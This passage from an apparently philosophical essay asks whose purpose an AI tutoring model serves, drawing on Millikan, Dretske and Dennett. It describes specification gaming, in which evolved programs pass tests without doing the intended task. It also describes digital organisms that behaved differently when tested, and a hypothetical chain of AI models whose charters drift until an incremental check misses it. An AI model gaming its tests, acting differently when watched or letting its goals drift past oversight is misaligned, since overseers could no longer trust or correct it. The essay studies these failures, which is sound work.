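where *R* is the immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, and *Q(s′, a′)* is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose a tutor sets a puzzle that earns nothing at once but leads to a state from which it expects a reward of 10. With γ at 0.9 and a starting estimate of zero, the formula gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Training therefore raises the estimated value of setting the puzzle because of what comes after it. Butlin also accepts methods that credit an action with all the reward that followed, which is closer to how developers usually train language models.

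By contrast, a developer could train a second model to copy a tutor's transcripts. It might behave identically, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because the usefulness of each action shaped the transcripts but not the second model's training. In our example, the tutor may have its own reason for giving answers, that they bring high ratings, if the research agent trained it by reinforcement learning over whole lessons, but not if it used imitation. People often let a research agent choose the training method, so they may also be letting it decide whether the product has any ends of its own.

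It is unclear how much learning this takes. Dennett reports Dretske's remark that an artefact could acquire original intentionality but couldn't have it at the moment of creation. *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* (1993) questions this requirement and suggests that engineers could load a machine with states that are bound to become representations once it starts work. Dennett thinks there is no threshold, and that the ability to respond flexibly to new situations matters more than any particular history. Copied weights favour his view, because if a company copies a trained tutoring model onto a second computer, it would be odd to say that only the original has reasons until the copy has given some lessons.

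On Millikan's account, therefore, the tutor exists to help pupils understand, while on Dretske's it may give them answers for the sake of ratings. The argument from derivation is right about what the tutor is supposed to do, but it is little help in predicting what the tutor will do when teaching and ratings conflict.

### An antenna and some falling towers

In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites, the Space Technology 5 mission, with a radio antenna whose shape no engineer had designed. It looked like a bent paper clip. Engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center had written a program that generated wire shapes, simulated how well each would send and receive signals, scored them using the mission's requirements, and bred variations of the best. When NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit, the antenna they had evolved no longer met the requirements. The engineers mainly changed how the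 program scored the shapes, and had new designs within about a month.

Nobody had a reason for any particular bend in the antenna, but its purpose was plainly human. It did what the engineers wanted, it came from their decision, and they could replace it when their needs changed. All three were true at once, so we can't tell from the antenna which of them matters. The antenna also had no goals of its own that could compete with theirs.

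Other evolutionary searches also scored well without doing what people intended. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects many such stories from researchers. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures and scored them by their speed, hoping for interesting ways to move. Some became tall, rigid towers that fell over fast enough to score well. In another project, a program that repairs software produced a sorting routine that always returned an empty list. It passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

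These searches, like the antenna's, began with a human aim and a score that somebody wrote to express it. That shared history doesn't make falling over Sims's purpose in the way that radio contact was NASA's. The second step of the argument fails here because each round selected for the score, which only sometimes served the aim. On Millikan's account, the falling has a function of its own because earlier towers survived by falling, but the tower is still a failed walker as a product of Sims's project.

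Sims could see the towers fall and change the rules, but correction isn't always so quick. Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied faster than its parent. Speeds rose anyway, because the organisms evolved not to copy at all when they received inputs typical of the test. When he gave the test the same kind of inputs as the main environment, they evolved to use their faster methods only some of the time, at random, so some of them passed. Although Ofria had complete power over the system throughout, he succeeded only when he tracked speeds along each line of descent.

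### Five generations of tutors

Suppose the tutoring company's founders write a charter for a first model, which trains a second, and so on for five generations. Each model may reword the charter it works from, and each has a sensible reason for doing so. To measure the drift, somebody compares what the charters would have a tutor do in 100 sample situations. Each rewording changes the response in 10 situations, none of which an earlier rewording had changed.

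| Generation | Charter | Reason for the change | Agreement with the founders |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Founders | Help pupils understand mathematics | | 100 |
| 1 | Teach pupils to solve problems unaided | Understanding is hard to measure | 90 |
| 2 | Help pupils solve problems correctly | Most pupils need hints at first | 80 |
| 3 | Get pupils' problems solved correctly and fast | Pupils give up when help is slow | 70 |
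| 4 | Keep pupils satisfied with the help they get | Pupils rate fast, correct help highly | 60 |
| 5 | Keep pupils coming back | Satisfied pupils return | 50 |

The fifth tutor does pupils' homework for them, and they come back every day because they can't do it themselves. Each charter agrees with the one before it in 90 situations. An automatic check that allows up to 15 disagreements with the previous charter would pass all five charters. If the check compared each charter with the founders' text instead, it would reject the second.

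If history alone decides whose purpose this is, it always remains the founders', because the fifth model descends from their decision as surely as the first. But that would be true even if the fifth charter told the tutor to keep pupils ignorant, so this answer doesn't help founders who want to know whether the company is still doing what they set it up to do. On Millikan's theory, the answer also depends on the founders' instructions. If they told every generation to serve the original aim, a fifth tutor that no longer does so is a broken tool of theirs, but if they told each generation to follow its predecessor, the same tutor is working properly.

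Fidelity gives a more useful answer. Take a pupil who hands in correct homework and has learned nothing. Under the first generation's charter this is a failure, and under the third it is a success. The second charter is ambiguous, because a hint can help a pupil think or replace her thinking. Dennett holds that when several readings of a function are well supported, none is the right one, so he would say there may be no fact to find here. The third rewording is therefore the earliest one that clearly changes the purpose. It still agrees with the founders' charter in 70 situations out of 100, but the 30 disagreements include the case the founders cared about most.

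The founders' later decisions can override this. If they restore the old text after the third rewording, the change was a mistake within their project. If they decide that tired pupils need fast answers, the third charter becomes theirs, however little it resembles the original. If they give up on teaching mathematics, a company still faithful to the original charter would be pursuing a goal they no longer have. But the power to change the charter isn't enough, because founders who are told only that each version agrees with the last in 90 per cent of cases will probably never use it.

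The power to correct a goal isn't always necessary either. Dennett's sleeper can't correct anything for four centuries, but if her robot guards her as she planned, it is still carrying out her purpose, much as an executor carries out a will. History is necessary, though it isn't sufficient. If another company happened to write the same charter word for word, its tutors wouldn't be serving these founders. Millikan similarly concludes that if an exact double of a person formed by cosmic accident, its heart would have no function, because it would have the wrong history.

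If the founders have gone for good, their purpose ends at about the third rewording. If they are watching and would object, the company is still theirs but is going wrong. If the fifth model learned by reinforcement that returning pupils bring reward, the goal of keeping pupils coming back might by then be its own. If it only imitated earlier tutors, the goal may not belong to anyone.

Even a perfectly faithful chain would eventually need to consult someone. The founders wrote "understand mathematics" without saying whether pupils should still learn long division when software will always do it for them. Two tutors could disagree about that and both be faithful to the charter. The founders can decide if they are alive and reachable, but otherwise one of the models will.
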